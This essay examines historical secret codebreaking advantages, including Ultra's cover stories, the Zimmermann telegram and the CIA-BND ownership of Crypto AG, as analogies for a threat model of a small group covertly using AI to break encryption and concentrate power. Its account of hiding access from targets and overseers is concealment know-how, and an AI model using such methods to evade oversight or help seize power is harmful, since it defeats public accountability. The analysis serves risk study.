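# Historical signals intelligence advantages and the risk of covert AI-enabled power concentration

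## What a secret intelligence advantage is, and why AI revives the question

Signals intelligence is intelligence gained by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The US National Security Agency's public *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* includes signals from radars and weapons systems in its definition. Most large states collect signals intelligence, and most assume that their rivals collect it on them. A secret intelligence advantage is a narrower case in which one party (the holder) can read communications that another party (the target) believes are private.

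Governments have held such advantages over enemies, allies and sometimes their own citizens, in a few cases for decades. For a long time this was mostly a subject for historians. It has come up again because AI systems have become good at finding flaws in software and cryptography. A handful of people with the best AI might be able to read far more than any agency ever has, and use what they read to take power at home.

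### How messages are intercepted, encrypted and read

A radio message reaches anyone with a suitable receiver. Intercepting a message on a cable requires a tap on the line or the help of the company that runs it. An email crosses machines belonging to several companies, any of which can keep a copy. Senders who care about privacy therefore assume that someone is listening, and they encrypt their messages by scrambling them with a cipher and a key. The cipher is a fixed procedure, and the key is a secret setting that determines how the procedure scrambles a particular message. Anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling, but someone with only the scrambled text should be unable to read it, even if they know exactly how the cipher works.

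The internet adds a difficulty because a customer's browser and a bank's server have usually had no chance to agree on a key beforehand. Public-key cryptography solves this. In its simplest form, the bank publishes a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps secret a private key that unlocks it. The two keys are mathematically related, so in principle anyone can calculate the private key from the public one, but the calculation would take impractically long by any known method. Anyone who found a fast method could immediately break everything that relies on the same mathematics.

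Cryptanalysis is the study of reading encrypted messages without the key. It often starts from a guess about what a message contains. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a recent case involving Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. A user asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra whether it could break any of a published set of unbroken Enigma messages. The model picked the most promising one and guessed that it contained the place name Rosenow twice in a row. It then wrote a software version of the Bombe, the wartime machine for testing Enigma settings, and searched until it found the correct key. An intercepted message turned back into readable text is called a decrypt.

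Automation in signals intelligence is much older than AI. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI*, Enigma and similar devices threatened to overwhelm human codebreakers, and Britain responded in part by building its own machines. These eventually included the electronic computer Colossus, which by 1944 was working against even harder cipher systems.

A decrypted message still needs work before officials can use it. It may be in a foreign language and full of technical detail, and the NSA describes its job as understanding the material, interpreting it and getting it to officials in time for them to act. That takes linguists, mathematicians, analysts and engineers. Needing so many specialists has presumably limited what a few people could do with intercepts on their own.

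Encrypted messages that nobody can read yet are worth keeping too. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), cites a warning from the US standards agency NIST that an adversary may store encrypted data now in the hope that a quantum computer will decrypt it later. This is one reason for the current move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A mathematical discovery that breaks a code this year can likewise expose messages sent ten years ago, if someone kept copies.

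### Why access is worth most while the target is ignorant of it

Some military capabilities may stop working altogether once the other side finds out about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast these with capabilities like a new tank, which still works after the enemy learns about it. During the 1960s, the United States was very successful at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. They did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the capability.

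When a target discovers that its communications are being read, the remedy usually costs less than rebuilding a submarine. The target can change the key, replace the cipher, or send a courier. It can also keep using the channel to send false information, which is worse for the holder of the advantage. Even a target that does none of this will talk less freely, and its messages will be less useful because much of their value came from candour.

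There are exceptions. After the downing of a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that the Soviets were lying about what had happened. Green and Long suggest that this sacrificed little, because the ability to pick up low-level voice traffic was hardly unique and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an overhaul. In a later study, *Conceal or Reveal?*, they similarly argue that states in peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt. A break into a rival's best cipher is close to the opposite case, because it is hard to replace and easy to counter.

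### Three routes to access

The holder of a secret intelligence advantage can break the cipher, weaken the equipment before anyone buys it, or enter the systems where messages are stored. These methods give access to different information and tend to fail in different ways.

Breaking a cipher is the classic method. The interception and calculation happen away from the target's machines, so the target has nothing to notice, and a single success may open every message sent under the same cipher. Ultra, the British name for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers in the Second World War, came from this method. But the holder cannot control how long the cipher stays in use, and a routine upgrade can end the access as completely as a leak would, even if the target suspects nothing.

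Weakening equipment works because most governments and firms buy their encryption from someone else. If the holder controls or influences the manufacturer, it can have a flaw built into the product that only the holder knows how to use. The standard example is Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that American and West German intelligence secretly owned. This access can survive many changes of key because the flaw is in the machine. But it reaches only the manufacturer's customers, and people inside the manufacturer must either keep the secret or remain unaware of it.

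Breaking into the target's systems avoids the cipher altogether, because a message has to be readable on the device where someone writes or reads it. Intruders often get in through a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. This is the messiest of the three routes, because intruders usually leave traces that a defender might find, and each new system has tended to take fresh work. It's also the only one that directly gives the holder control as well as knowledge, since someone inside a system may be able to alter records or issue commands. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes a scenario in which an actor with a strong lead in hacking breaks into many military AI systems at once and either disables them or uses them to stage a coup.

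### Universal access and covert power concentration

Universal access means the hypothetical ability to read or enter almost any digital system, gained in this case through AI. Nobody has ever had it. Past holders of secret intelligence advantages could read only particular ciphers, or the messages of a particular firm's customers, and usually with gaps and delays. But UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as writing that sufficiently powerful AI "could be used to compromise any computer system in the world". Even if he is right, universal access would not extend to paper, face-to-face conversation or much of what people never write down.

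*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Its definition of extreme concentration has three conditions. AI has to let a single actor or small group acquire power, the group has to use it to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement has to become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Covert power concentration is the variant in which the group hides its methods from the people who would otherwise stop it. Reading everyone's messages doesn't by itself meet the second or third condition, and it might meet the first only if the reader can act on what they learn.

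It matters who gains an intelligence advantage and over whom. A state that reads its rivals' messages gains an advantage over other states, and in principle the whole country benefits. A small group that reads the messages of its own society's judges, generals, journalists and opposition politicians gains an advantage over its fellow citizens, and it has to hide this from its colleagues as well as its targets. Both can use the same technical capability. The NSA says it is kept focused on foreigners by rules and overseers, including federal law, an executive order that restricts collection on Americans, two congressional committees and a special court. These safeguards all depend on the overseers knowing that the capability exists. If a group acquired one privately, inside a company or a small part of government, the overseers initially wouldn't know about it.

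Finding mathematical weaknesses and software flaws has required scarce experts, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Many copies of an AI could do the same work for whoever controls them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) treats it as a risk factor, which it calls exclusive access, if only a few people can use the most capable AI. Those people might secretly get something close to universal access. They could then learn who opposes them and what their opponents plan, and act first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could suddenly, and possibly in secret, give someone enormous power that bypasses existing democratic oversight. He doesn't think either governments or companies can safely hold such power unchecked. Pruet and colleagues note that advances made within a small data centre may be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe. There is some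 evidence that AI could do the experts' work. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

### From access to power

Reading people's mail is far from enough to rule them. The holder of a secret intelligence advantage has to gain access, hide it, choose when to use it, convert it into power, and keep it.

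Governments hide their access with compartments, which are closed lists of people allowed to know a particular secret, and cover stories, which are false but believable accounts of how they obtained the information they act on. Both methods have drawbacks. Compartments, for example, leave very few people able to take a secret capability into account when planning. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many of the players lack clearance for the relevant programmes, so they aren't told how secret capabilities work and have to trust that they will. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". The few officials who do see the whole picture are senior and very busy.

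Choosing when to use secret access is a gamble because each use may reveal it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014) modeled this choice for attacks on computer networks, using two terms that are useful far beyond computing. Stealth is the chance that access survives being used, and persistence is the chance that it survives if the holder leaves it alone. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* quotes Iliev as saying that a good resource has both, but a resource can easily have one without the other. For example, a holder might know of a software flaw that could be used unnoticed but that the next update will probably remove, so waiting would gain very little.

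Conversion is the step that turns secret knowledge into military, diplomatic or political results, and it depends on things unrelated to codebreaking. Knowing where an enemy convoy will be tomorrow doesn't help a navy without ships in range. At home, a group that knows every rival's plans still needs police willing to make arrests or legislators willing to vote its way, or some replacement for them. Seizing one institution might also be only a step, because, as 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution makes all of the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government in the world.

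Keeping the advantage is difficult partly because other people can discover the same thing. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in secret, and researchers outside the agency published it some years later. Pruet and colleagues use this as an example of a technological secret, meaning one that a clever enough person or a good enough AI can find without stealing anything. Access to messages can be lost in this way, but a group that uses a short period of secret access to entrench itself, in the sense that Stead and Hobbs describe, may keep its power after the access ends.

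### What historical analogy is good for

The difficulties in this chain come more from the situation than from the technology. A wartime ministry that has broken an enemy cipher and a small group with a powerful AI both face a target that would respond if it knew, and both must act on what they learn without explaining how they learned it. The old cases are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses for a threat model, which is a structured account of who might do harm, how, and what stands in the way. They can suggest which steps tended to go wrong and who was in a position to notice. Stead and Hobbs give history similar weight, listing case studies alongside current trends and the potential effects of AI as inputs for judging likelihood and severity.

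The cases can't be used to estimate a probability, because there is no available count of attempts and successes under similar conditions. Historians know about advantages that leaked or that governments eventually declassified, but not those that stayed completely secret, so secrets look shorter-lived than they were. The record also mostly omits occasions when people with access to an advantage considered abusing it and decided against it, which probably makes abuse look more common than it was.

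The conditions may also have changed. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, and that base rate is very reassuring. But 80,000 Hours argues that coups have needed many people to help, or at least not to interfere, and that a workforce of AI systems could remove that need. If so, the old rate is a poor guide to the new risk. This argument is itself a forecast about what AI will be able to do and who will control it, however, and the lack of a usable base rate is no reason to assume the risk is high. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security officials and experts about AI, and found nobody confident of predicting how it will affect relations between states. They also judge that nobody can currently quantify how far AI will disrupt the timescales of military science.

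## How holders hid what they could read

Ultra was hard to hide because the British wanted to use it every day. The historian R. A. Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that by 1945 the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park had broken more than 200 networks of Enigma keys, though many only irregularly or for a while. The decrypts influenced nearly all the major battles in the western theatre. Each time Allied ships or aircraft turned up in the right place, German officers had a reason to ask how the Allies had known to be there.

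Britain and the United States wrote detailed rules to keep the enemy from discovering that its messages were being read. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a secret post-war study for the board that coordinated American communications intelligence, reproduces the Ultra regulations of March 1944. The officials who drafted them worried about captured documents, intercepted messages, talkative prisoners, and operations so well aimed that only a codebreaker could have planned them. Restricting the intelligence to a few trusted people greatly reduces the first three risks but not the fourth, which comes from acting on the intelligence.

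### The list and the couriers

At a field headquarters the list normally consisted of the commander, the chief of staff, and the senior officers for intelligence, operations and plans. Headquarters below the level of an army got nothing, except in special cases such as a corps operating on its own. Recipients read the regulations and signed a form about the penalties for a breach, which would still apply after the war. An officer who changed jobs lost his access and signed a second undertaking, and the regulations strongly discouraged posting him anywhere the enemy might capture him. London and Washington kept complete lists of names. Commanders could have other staff officers added, and USCIB found at least two American headquarters where they had.

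Macfilos' *Ultra secret sensationalist nonsense* (2021) recounts how Group Captain F. W. Winterbotham of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, set up Special Liaison Units to carry decrypts separately from ordinary army signals. These small teams held the special ciphers and worked beside each headquarters that received Ultra. When a message came in from Bletchley Park, the unit deciphered it, logged it and gave it to people on the list of approved recipients. At any headquarters below an army group, the unit later took the paper back and destroyed it. A commander who wanted a colleague elsewhere to see a message had to ask the unit to forward it. Questions and comments about a decrypt also had to be sent in the special ciphers.

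The Germans had codebreakers too. In an agreement of June 1943, which the US Department of Defense has released, Britain and the United States undertook to send decrypts only in their most secure systems. For army headquarters in the field this meant one-time pads, which are sheets of random key that sender and receiver use once and destroy. Nobody can break a one-time pad if its users never reuse or lose a sheet, but pads are slow to use. According to a US Army synthesis in the NSA's records, a team with cipher machines could handle at least three times as many messages as a team with pads. The rule requiring pads dated from North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters, and it stayed in force in Europe after that danger had largely passed.

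American commands also had a specialist officer to explain Ultra and advise on its use. About 28 men served in these posts, and the largest group had been civilian lawyers. They needed a cover story for their own colleagues, who could see a newcomer briefing the general behind a locked door. Some used titles such as "Russian Liaison" or "GAF Specialist" (for German Air Force). At several commands, the secrecy caused jealousies that hindered their work.

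Allies outside the list were not told where the intelligence came from. In the last year of the war, a French army fought under the American Sixth Army Group, whose Ultra officers were not to let the French suspect that the source existed. According to USCIB, on the few occasions when something urgent came up, these officers made up a roughly correct story out of agents' reports and air reconnaissance. Otherwise the French benefited only through the Americans' ordinary estimates of German strength, which were unusually good. The French couldn't know this, and protested indignantly for about six months that the estimates were far too low before they began to trust them.

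A holder can also be too secretive. The congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor thought Washington had shared its Japanese decrypts, known as Magic, too narrowly. Its majority concluded that officials had valued the secrecy of the break more than the information it produced, which left many policymakers unaware of the most relevant facts about Japan. The committee thought paraphrasing the decrypts would have protected the source well enough.

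### Giving the enemy another explanation

Early in the war the British passed decrypts off as reports from spies. Ratcliff describes the best known of these, a fictional agent called Boniface who supposedly worked in German command offices. Brigadier Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later recalled that some officials knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others, he said, guessed it and were a hazard because the codebreakers had no control over them. The least imaginative believed the story and threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence, called the cover story amateurish in the London Review of Books. The Admiralty never used it, but Churchill liked it so much that he kept mentioning Boniface until the end of the war.

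A spy is a less reliable source than a decrypt, so anyone who believed the information came from a spy had good reason to discount it, even when it was true. The British dropped this cover story by the end of 1943, although USCIB attributes this to political reasons rather than to any failure of the cover.

Finding the same information through a second source gave better cover. Under the 1944 regulations, a commander could not attack a specific target revealed by Ultra unless his forces had also carried out suitable reconnaissance. He had to camouflage any action so that the enemy could not trace it to Ultra alone, and a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify putting the source at risk. His orders to subordinates who were not on the list to receive Ultra could never contain the precise time, date or place of a German operation, or a ship's name learned from Ultra. Pilots were to hear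 only details that they needed and that another source, such as a reconnaissance flight, might have supplied.

One morning during the campaign in Germany, a decrypt showed a strong concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. According to the NSA document, the chief of staff and the intelligence officer of the American air command then ordered a visual reconnaissance of an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers that was already nearby. By evening the airmen claimed more than 400 vehicles destroyed. Anyone on the ground would have seen a scout plane followed by an attack, as they would expect to if no message had been decrypted.

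American rules of August 1945 for intercepts of a lower grade than Ultra required commanders to send reconnaissance before an attack, early enough and in such a way that the enemy would believe it had prompted the attack. The British had done much the same in the Mediterranean, sending aircraft to "discover" Axis supply convoys whose sailings they already knew about.

Reconnaissance was one of several disguises. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. American bombers destroyed them within hours and hit at least two similar targets nearby as cover. When air intelligence officers learned from Ultra that conventional fighters were protecting German jets during take-off and landing, they presented this as a guess from ordinary radio monitoring, which had already shown both kinds of aircraft flying at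 the same times. The US Navy gave its Atlantic commanders estimates of U-boat positions and attributed them to direction-finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on it from several stations. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had some new or greatly improved long-range detection device.

Sometimes the Allies didn't need to disguise an attack based on a decrypt. When their air forces were bombing inhabited places a dozen miles behind the front every day, and a decrypt placed a German division in a particular village, staff officers could add the village to the next list of targets. One more bombed village wouldn't stand out. A side that is already strong and busy can hide a secret advantage more easily, because each suspicious act is harder to notice among many ordinary ones.

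It is less clear how well people followed the rules. The NSA document says perfect security is impossible and admits that commanders at times found the temptation to skip the cover almost irresistible. One Ultra officer put up a poster summarizing the regulations in five precepts. In May 1943, Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* warned that the Allies were still giving away information that the enemy must know could only come from intercepted field signals. That warning concerned low-grade traffic, where each side knew the other was listening and the secret was how much they understood. USCIB judged the late-war rules sound and adequate. It was assessing its own work, but the Germans' continued use of Enigma supports its judgment.

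### The Coventry story

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is that Churchill let German bombers destroy Coventry rather than reveal it. The raid on the night of 14 November 1940 killed 507 civilians and seriously injured 420, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

Winterbotham made the claim in *The Ultra Secret* (1974), the book that revealed the reading of Enigma to most of the world. As *Winston Churchill and the Bombing of Coventry* summarises his account, the name Coventry appeared in clear in a decrypt at three o'clock on the afternoon of the raid, and he immediately telephoned it to one of the prime minister's private secretaries. McIver (2002), in *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence*, traces the wider legend to that book and two others, by Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson. Winterbotham's account can't simply be dismissed,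 since he ran the system that distributed decrypts, but he wrote it entirely from memory more than thirty years later.

Historians began to object almost at once. Strange History (2015) singles out a 1976 article by N. E. Evans on air intelligence and the raid. Decrypts from 12 November onwards showed that the Luftwaffe was preparing a very large attack, but the prevailing view, according to Teaching History with 100 Objects' *Enigma cipher machine*, is that the British could not identify the target. The Germans used a code word for Coventry, *Korn*, which British intelligence did not recognise, and the Air Ministry thought London the more likely target. Churchill set off for the country that afternoon but turned back to spend the night in London because he expected the bombers there, which he would have been unlikely to do if his office had just taken a call about Coventry.

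By late that afternoon the RAF had a better idea of the target, but it got this from the radio beams that guided the German bombers. It sent up more than a hundred fighter sorties and attacked the bombers' airfields, with little effect. The beams also make the story's supposed motive, protecting Enigma, less plausible. Both sides knew that Britain was tracking and jamming the beams, and this could have explained any extra defence of Coventry.

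The dilemma was real, since the 1944 regulations required commanders to give up some gains to protect the source. Coventry isn't an example of it, although Anglotopia (2025) still called the claim persistent when introducing an interview about the raid.

### Two cover stories for one telegram

In early 1917 Britain had to hide an intelligence source from both Germany and the United States. Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, had sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would give Mexico money and agree to let it reconquer Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking office under Captain William Hall, had intercepted the telegram and read most of it. The British badly wanted the Americans in the war, and the telegram could do a great deal to persuade them to join.

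Room 40 had found the telegram on American cables. Britain had cut Germany's transatlantic cables at the start of the war, and the State Department had agreed to carry enciphered German messages over its own. The Washington Times (2012) quotes the historian Thomas Boghardt as saying that the Americans took these messages on trust, without knowing what was in them. The cables ran through London, where Room 40 read both the German messages and the American ones. If Hall simply handed over the telegram, Berlin would learn that Britain had broken its code, and Washington would learn that Britain was reading its diplomatic messages.

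*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the NSA's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, explains how Hall got round this. The German legation in Mexico City didn't hold the newer code, 0075, so the embassy in Washington re-enciphered the message in an older one, 13040, gave it a new date and heading, and forwarded it by commercial telegraph. Hall obtained a copy from the Mexico City telegraph office. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 001*, his people bribed an employee, and the British were willing to sacrifice the older code. The second copy let Room 40 fill the gaps in the text it already had. The new date and heading would also suggest to everyone that the leak was in Mexico.

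On 22 February the British gave the telegram to the American ambassador, along with the Mexican story, which he accepted. They also helped the Americans build a cover story of their own. The US government retrieved the enciphered original from Western Union's Washington office and sent it to London, where an American embassy official deciphered it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could then truthfully say that his own people had obtained and deciphered it. His officials told the public they couldn't reveal more without endangering lives. Ehrman (2013), reviewing Boghardt's *The Zimmermann Telegram*, notes that the United States did not discover until the 1930s that Britain had been reading its traffic.

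*Cryptologic Quarterly* prints a translation of the German foreign ministry investigators' report of 4 April 1917. The investigators reasoned that if the Americans could read code 0075, their ambassador in Berlin would hardly have passed the message on, and the newspapers would have printed the original date of 16 January instead of 19 January. They accepted that code 13040 had been in use for years and that an enemy might have worked out part of it. But the published text had no gaps, even at "Arizona", which took four code groups, and they thought it improbable that anyone had reconstructed so much. They also thought that someone who possessed the code would surely have published the serial number and the opening instruction to "decipher yourself", to prove that the telegram was real.

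The remaining explanation was betrayal. Twelve officials in Washington had access to the cabinet that held the deciphered text, and most had been alone with it at some point. The investigators also cited Secretary of State Robert Lansing's refusal to say more for fear of endangering lives, but that refusal was part of the American cover story. Their reasoning was careful, but much of it assumed that their opponent would show everything he had, which Hall had gone to great trouble to avoid.

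### Why the Germans went on trusting Enigma

German officers in the next war had far more evidence, and they investigated many times. According to Ratcliff, the inquiries repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure and blamed the leaks on every other possible source, including Germany's own radio operators. The navy investigated in 1941, after British warships quickly hunted down most of the supply ships sent to support the battleship *Bismarck*. It considered treachery, direction-finding and captured key lists, and kept the cipher. It investigated again in early 1943, when convoys seemed to be steering around lines of waiting U-boats. Apart from a few doubtful cases, U-boat headquarters attributed the enemy's knowledge mainly to airborne radar. Later that year it ordered crews to switch off their radar-warning receivers because it believed Allied aircraft were homing in on them.

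These suspicions misled the investigators partly because they were reasonable. Allied radar and direction-finding had improved and were helping to sink U-boats. The navy also took the risk of capture seriously. Captain Heinz Bonatz, a former head of its codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, insisted in 1970 that it had taken every necessary measure in case a machine fell into enemy hands. But stolen keys expire, so a capture would help the enemy only for a limited time. The investigators already believed that an enemy could not work out new keys month after month without stealing them.

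Their confidence came from the number of possible substitutions for each letter typed. Ratcliff gives the makers' figure of more than 15 million million. Trying one a second would take nearly half a million years, which seemed conclusive in an age of punch cards. The calculation is right, but it only measures the work of trying every possibility in turn. Bletchley Park instead gave its Bombes a crib, a guess at part of the message, to work from.

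Enigma could never encipher a letter as itself, which made this easier. Suppose a codebreaker slides a 20-letter crib along a message to find where it fits. If the letters behave as though random, each letter of the crib has a 25 in 26 chance of differing from the message letter below it, so a wrong position survives with probability (25/26)^20, or about 46 percent. The codebreaker can therefore rule out more than half of the wrong positions by eye, before any machine starts, however many possible keys Enigma has.

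Bletchley Park got many of its cribs because of how the Germans organised their communications. The armed services, the police, the railways and the Nazi Party all used their own variations of Enigma. Ratcliff explains that because the services coordinated poorly, they sometimes had to repeat whole messages word for word in several keys. Bletchley Park then used the messages it had read in easy keys as cribs for the hard ones.

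Poor coordination can also keep a target from adding up its suspicions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts at odds of 100 to 1 against the enemy having broken the cipher, and that each suspicious loss is twice as likely if the enemy has. Seven independent losses would take him past even odds, since 2^7 is 128. If a scout plane appeared before every attack, so that each loss was only 1.1 times as likely if the cipher was broken, he would need 49 losses. He would need 145 if the number of possible keys had so impressed him that he started at a million to one. And if three services each keep their own tally, their combined evidence can pass the threshold long before any one of them notices. Cover can therefore work without convincing the target, by making each incident weak evidence, especially when the target is overconfident and its services don't pool their evidence.

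Ratcliff blames this on a system in which specialists would not admit mistakes or ask for outside help to investigate them, and gives little weight to Nazism or individual stupidity. She contrasts that system with the largely civilian British staff, who kept challenging the security of their own ciphers as well as the enemy's. The Germans' certainty outlived the war. When a Polish book reported in 1967 that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, former German officers dismissed it as wishful thinking. Three years later, Bonatz argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, which is close to what the investigators of 1917 had assumed.

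His better argument was that his service had been reading Allied naval signals during the war, and would have seen evidence in them if the Allies had broken Enigma. This was a sensible test, perhaps the best available to a target, but it failed because the Allies sent Ultra only in ciphers the Germans couldn't read, and disguised any information from it that they sent in other ciphers. The British broadcast regular estimates of U-boat positions to their convoys, and the B-Dienst read many of them. German staff officers searched these estimates for knowledge that radar and direction-finding could not explain, and found very little.

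### Allied ciphers that the Axis could read

The B-Dienst's ability to run this test was itself a serious Allied failure. By 1941 its reports already gave the designations, code names and routes of British convoys, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. They also included messages between the Admiralty and its attaché in Turkey, one of which concerned two destroyers and a submarine for the Turkish navy. The reports generally didn't indicate which cipher a message came from, so the Germans were protecting their sources to some extent too.

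The B-Dienst's greatest success was against Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies shared for Atlantic convoys. Users replaced each word or phrase with a number from a codebook, then disguised the number with digits from a long table. The more messages the navies sent, the more often two messages used the same stretch of the table, and codebreakers could compare those messages to remove the disguise. The B-Dienst read a large share of this traffic from early 1942 until the Allies replaced the cipher in June 1943, though often too late for U-boats to act on it. During this period, Special Liaison Units protected decrypts with one-time pads, but the convoys those decrypts were meant to save received their routes in a cipher the enemy could read.

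This complicates Ratcliff's contrast between the two sides. The British questioned their own ciphers more than the Germans did, but they too had doubts about this cipher for a long time without acting on them. The British got proof by running Bonatz's test in the other direction, finding details in decrypted U-boat signals that could only have come from Allied convoy messages. For most of 1942 Bletchley Park could not read the Atlantic U-boats' traffic, so it could not make this comparison during the months when the German break was causing much of its damage.

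The Americans had a similar blind spot in Cairo. The British shared a great deal with Colonel Bonner Fellers, the US military attaché there, including their strength, losses and plans. He reported it all to Washington in detail, using what the Americans called the Black Code. Italian agents secretly copied that code from the US embassy in Rome in 1941, and German codebreakers were reading it as well. During the first half of 1942 General Erwin Rommel, commanding the German forces in North Africa, sometimes had Fellers's reports within hours of their transmission. In June Fellers reported that British raiders were about to attack Axis airfields, and defenders were waiting for them at several of the airfields.

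Fellers was following his instructions and using the cipher his government had given him, so a hunt for a careless or disloyal officer would have found nothing. The British worked out the leak from Enigma decrypts, which referred to a remarkably good source in Egypt and repeated details that matched the attaché's reports. They told the Americans, who changed the cipher at the end of June 1942. Rommel lost the source just as he was advancing on El Alamein.

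## Secret access built into equipment: Crypto AG

From June 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, the firm that dominated the world market for cipher machines. They made sure they could read messages encrypted on most of the machines it sold. They had less to fear from a change of cipher than Rommel did, because a target that replaced its machines might also buy the new ones from Crypto AG.

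The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020. They had a 96-page CIA history of the operation, finished by 2004, and recollections that BND veterans had compiled because they thought the American version inaccurate. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, find both accounts self-congratulatory but think their agreement on the essentials is compelling, given how much the two sides disagreed about the rest. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) says in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the CIA history is certainly genuine, though its details about Switzerland are often vague and some are wrong.

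### From a gentleman's agreement to ownership

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War from a field cipher machine. An American factory built 140,000 of them for the US Army. Many countries used his equipment after the war, and American codebreakers could read much of what they encrypted with it. In the early 1950s he developed the CX-52, which was much harder to break. His friend William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker, persuaded him to sell secure machines only to friendly countries and to sell the rest machines whose messages the Americans could read. Dover and Aldrich date this agreement to a dinner in Washington in 1951, while the University of Warwick's *Operation Rubicon* dates it to 1953.

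The most detailed public account is Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, by two curators who advised the reporters. They write that in 1960 the CIA turned the understanding into a contract that paid Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. The Americans later arranged to rewrite the instruction manuals too, so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use a machine securely.

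Until then the Americans had mainly kept good machines away from certain buyers, but electronics allowed them to design weak machines for those buyers. An electronic cipher machine typically uses a short key to generate a long stream of digits, which it mixes with the message. Peter Jenks of the NSA worked out how to design the circuit so that the stream looked random but the NSA could exploit it. Crypto AG then sold the design as its own.

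The flaw usually made the search for the key much shorter, and was rarely a master key. If a machine has 2^80 possible keys, for example, a flaw might let anyone who knows about it find the right one in 2^40 tries. At a million tries a second, searching all the keys would take about 38 billion years, and the shorter search about 13 days. The customer sees only the larger number and relies on it. The Germans made the same mistake with Enigma, but here the manufacturer was encouraging it.

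By the late 1960s Hagelin was old and ready to sell. French and German intelligence proposed to buy the firm together, and the Americans eventually joined the Germans on condition that the French stayed out. Hagelin sold the firm on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs.

The buyers hid behind a chain of intermediaries, each of whom knew very little. On paper the firm belonged to a Liechtenstein holding company, whose lawyers thought they were dealing with a German trust company. The trust company thought its client was the West German government's property administration, which was really a front for the BND. The firm had bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the paper. The BND then gave the CIA half of them under a separate memorandum, so that even the trust company didn't know Americans were involved. If anyone came close to identifying the buyers, the German electronics company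 Siemens would pretend to be the owner. This was plausible because Siemens really was advising Crypto AG on its products.

The chief executive knew who the owners were, but almost none of the staff did. German cipher officials passed their designs to the firm through the Siemens advisers. The NSA passed its designs through a consultancy that was a CIA front and through the American electronics company Motorola.

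### Who got the weak machines, and what they yielded

More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG. *CIA's Minerva Secret* (National Security Archive, 2020) reports that these included the South American military governments behind Operation Condor, a joint campaign against their political opponents. Under the original plan, NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland would get secure machines. The NSA kept taking allies off this list, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey, although the BND opposed selling allies machines whose messages could be read.

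GPDel found that Crypto AG never supplied the Swiss authorities with weak machines. Another company sold insecure machines to the Swiss government, including its intelligence services. SRF identified that company as Omnisec, which, according to Crypto Museum, also belonged to the CIA.

The agencies' own figures show how much intelligence the operation produced. In 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it would have read an estimated 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. By about 1980 it could read 96 percent of intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the two agencies had influenced. It could read only about 7 percent of traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies did not manage to control in those years. At the peak, Crypto AG's machines accounted for at least 40 percent of the NSA's decrypts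 of machine ciphers and about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reporting.

The 29 percent is the least certain of these numbers because it depends on a guess about what the customers would have bought instead. The number of messages is also a poor measure of their importance. The Soviet Union and China, which mattered most to Washington, were not customers.

### The engineers who kept fixing the machines

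Crypto AG's engineers constantly endangered the operation because they wanted to make secure machines. Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, replaced the weak cipher in a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read the traffic. The chief executive fired him in March 1977. The NSA and CIA thought this was a mistake, because Frutiger could be more dangerous as an angry former employee than he had been as a disobedient one inside the company.

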